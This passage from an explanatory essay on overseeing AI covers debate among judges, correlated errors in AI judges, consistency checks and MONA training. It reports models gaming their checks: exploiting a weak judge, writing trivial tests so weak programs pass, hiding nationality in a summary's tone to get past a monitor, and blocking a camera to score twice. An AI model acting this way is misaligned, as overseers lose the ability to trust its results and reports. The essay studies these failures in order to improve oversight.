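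Discussion among judges can work against a correct answer that few of them hold. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels that mixed different models with different personas did much better, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. A surprising output that is right will usually start with only minority support, so a panel of identical judges is a bad choice for evaluating it. Among human judges, discussion after the debate did not help, while a vote weighted by confidence was right 65% of the time.

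### Debate as a way of training

The experiments so far used debate to judge finished answers, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model on mathematics problems. The model earned its reward by convincing a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its answers were right. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

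Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

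Accuracy staying near its peak matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when a model starts getting worse, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, so the judge was rejecting correct answers. Limiting objections to 50 to 150 words fixed this. But the flaw in a grid plan may take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from making its point clearly.

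### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many developers have one model check another's work, and some use several models as a jury. Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Researchers can't measure this by counting how often two models agree, because any two good models will agree on most right answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer. Some of it may be harmless, since good models might both choose the wrong option that is closest to the truth.

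Goel and colleagues used a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The mistakes that remain are also harder for people to find, so people have more reason to hand the checking over to AI just as models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

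Looking inside the models doesn't seem to solve the problem of shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares two models' written verdicts on the same claims with the verdicts of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 13.3% for written verdicts and 9.1% for probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as the written ones (0.28 compared with 0.25). If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, even a correlation of 0.25 doubles the share that both accept, from 4% with independent errors to 8%.

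Asking one model the same question many times is weaker still. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that if a model has consistently learned an error in training, every sample will repeat it. The same would apply to a false rejection. If a model has learned from most of its sources that a certain treatment can't work, fifty samples may all reject a plan that uses it, and so may another company's model trained on the same papers.

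### Checking answers against one another

An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to show that two answers can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The evaluator asks the model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related that way. For instance, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

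Chess has many such relations. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change either side's prospects. Swapping the two sides' pieces and mirroring the board also leaves the player to move with the same prospects. An engine's evaluation should barely change after it plays its recommended move.

Fluri and colleagues applied these tests to hundreds of thousands of positions with Leela Chess Zero, which scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

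Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately searched for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

A failed check proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one. Passing proves much less, since an engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all of these chess tests. An engine can also pass if its errors are consistent. KataGo, for example, could misjudge a ring-shaped group and its mirror image in the same way.

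Consistency can still indicate quality. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and has to pay out at most $1. Forecasters that were more consistent by this measure tended to have better Brier scores, and for some types of check the correlation was above 0.9.

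Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had adjusted for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency can therefore help someone choose between forecasters, but only while the developers aren't training for it. Even then, it is evidence about a forecaster's general quality and gives little reason to believe one particular surprising forecast.

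### Picking the honest adviser

A few chess players tried an informal version of the overseer's problem. A weak player faced a computer opponent and got advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest and two wanted the weak player to lose, but the weak player didn't know which was which. The organiser managed only two games.

The player won the first game but misjudged the advisers, giving one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest one. The liars had earned trust by suggesting mostly good moves in the first half of the game. One of them talked the player out of a doubtful queen move that the honest adviser had recommended. Later the honest adviser proposed a pawn sacrifice, believing it led to a simple win, but it looked so suspicious that the player chose another move. The honest adviser wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to hold back good moves that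 looked like traps.

In the second game the player was a beginner and the advisers were much stronger. The honest adviser called a proposed capture a horrible blunder, but the player was running out of time, made the capture and lost. The advisers couldn't discuss anything more than a move or two ahead because the player couldn't follow it, so they had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do just as well.

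Two games are too few to tell how often people choose the wrong adviser. The beginner also struggled with chess notation and thought there was only one liar. But the second game illustrates a limit on debate that better debaters may not be able to remove, which is that someone who can't follow the decisive details has to choose between two plausible general claims. The players had one advantage over the engineers with the grid plan, because they could see how earlier advice had turned out before deciding whom to trust.

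### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Another approach is to make the judge stronger. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for ideas that strong players might lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

The researchers began with positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another, and searched for a pattern of internal activity that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program, after training on positions that showed the pattern, got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in other positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped patterns that fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

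Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which did not name or explain the ideas. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
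| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' improvement on new puzzles is evidence against rationalization, because stories made up to fit the puzzles they had studied should not have helped them solve new ones. David Wu doubts that anyone can usefully explain move 37 in words, but this kind of test doesn't require a verbal explanation. A Go professional who had grasped the idea behind the move should be able to predict when a strong program will play something similar.

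The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular ideas is suggestive at best. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, or that the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A second group of grandmasters, who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, would have helped to rule out these explanations. The researchers made that comparison only with the weaker version of the program, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions.

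The test compared the grandmasters' moves with AlphaZero's own choices, so it measured how well they could predict AlphaZero, not whether AlphaZero was right. Someone could also learn to predict an engine's mistakes, such as how KataGo will mishandle a ring-shaped group. To find out whether an idea is good, the grandmasters would have to use it in games or check it with an independent engine.

### Approving an action before its result

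All these methods try to improve the judge's verdict on whatever the AI system proposes. Farquhar and colleagues instead change training so that the system learns only strategies whose purpose its overseers can understand. They call their method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why they do. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion, given without seeing what happens:

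ordinary value of an action = immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA value of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer looks ahead and approves an action if it seems likely to be useful. An action that turns out to be useful for reasons the overseer can't see gets no extra reward, so training creates no incentive for the system to learn it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a training method called MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well with poor programs. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on a hidden set of good ones, so an evaluator who looked only at the reward would have preferred the worse model.

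In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary to get it past a monitor. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. After training with MONA, changing an applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions.

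The third setting was a simple game in which the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the system can block the camera and score twice. Using the project's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the system cheated this way in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9% of games.

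That result used a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with a learned one, the best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An overseer that approves too little can prevent useful work as well as cheating. Longer training might have helped, since Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps and the original experiment used about a million.

The overseer also has to give approval before the result is known. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed decision-maker did with each loan summary, the model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. MONA doesn't stop a system from cheating in a single step, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

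### What refusing surprising actions costs

Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because people did not foresee what it would do. Professionals wrongly rejected the move in 2016, but this did no harm because AlphaGo had already played it. Under MONA, the program would probably never have learned it, and nobody would have known that the program lacked a good move.

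The case for accepting this drawback is strongest when the measure of success is unreliable and failure is hard to undo. AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood, because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rule determines whether a power grid is run well, so a system rewarded for reporting few power cuts might learn to prevent them or to corrupt the reports, and the reported results would look the same.

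Suppose a surprising plan has passed the check from the first example and has a 32% chance of being right. It is worth trying only if the benefit of success would be more than about twice the harm of failure (68 ÷ 32). That is easy to work out for a new battery recipe, where failure wastes a week. But engineers who don't understand a grid plan can't say how bad its failure might be, so they can't tell whether it is worth trying.

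The argument against approving only what looks good to overseers is that their foresight is often poor. If they predict results as badly as the experts who rated research ideas for Si and colleagues, they will reject many good plans and still approve bad ones. The loss is also greatest where AI could help most, because overseers who could foresee every useful step would need the system less. In medicine, refusing a treatment that would have worked causes deaths just as approving a harmful one does, though nobody can identify the patients who died because of the refusal.

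Neither argument is decisive for every task. If a program can check the result exactly, as Lean does with a proof, refusing surprising steps gains almost nothing. Refusing also gains almost nothing when trials need few resources and are easy to reverse, provided the system can't tamper with the measurements. For the grid, refusing is the better policy until somebody can explain why the plan should work. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but they thought it might become necessary as reward hacking got harder to detect.

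Better foresight by overseers would reduce the loss in performance. An overseer can approve an action without being able to invent it, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could also consult a research team or a prediction market. They warn that traders might spot a hidden trick and bet that it will succeed without alerting the overseer. In Go, an overseer who could consult the program KataGo would have good reason to approve move 37 before seeing how the game ended.
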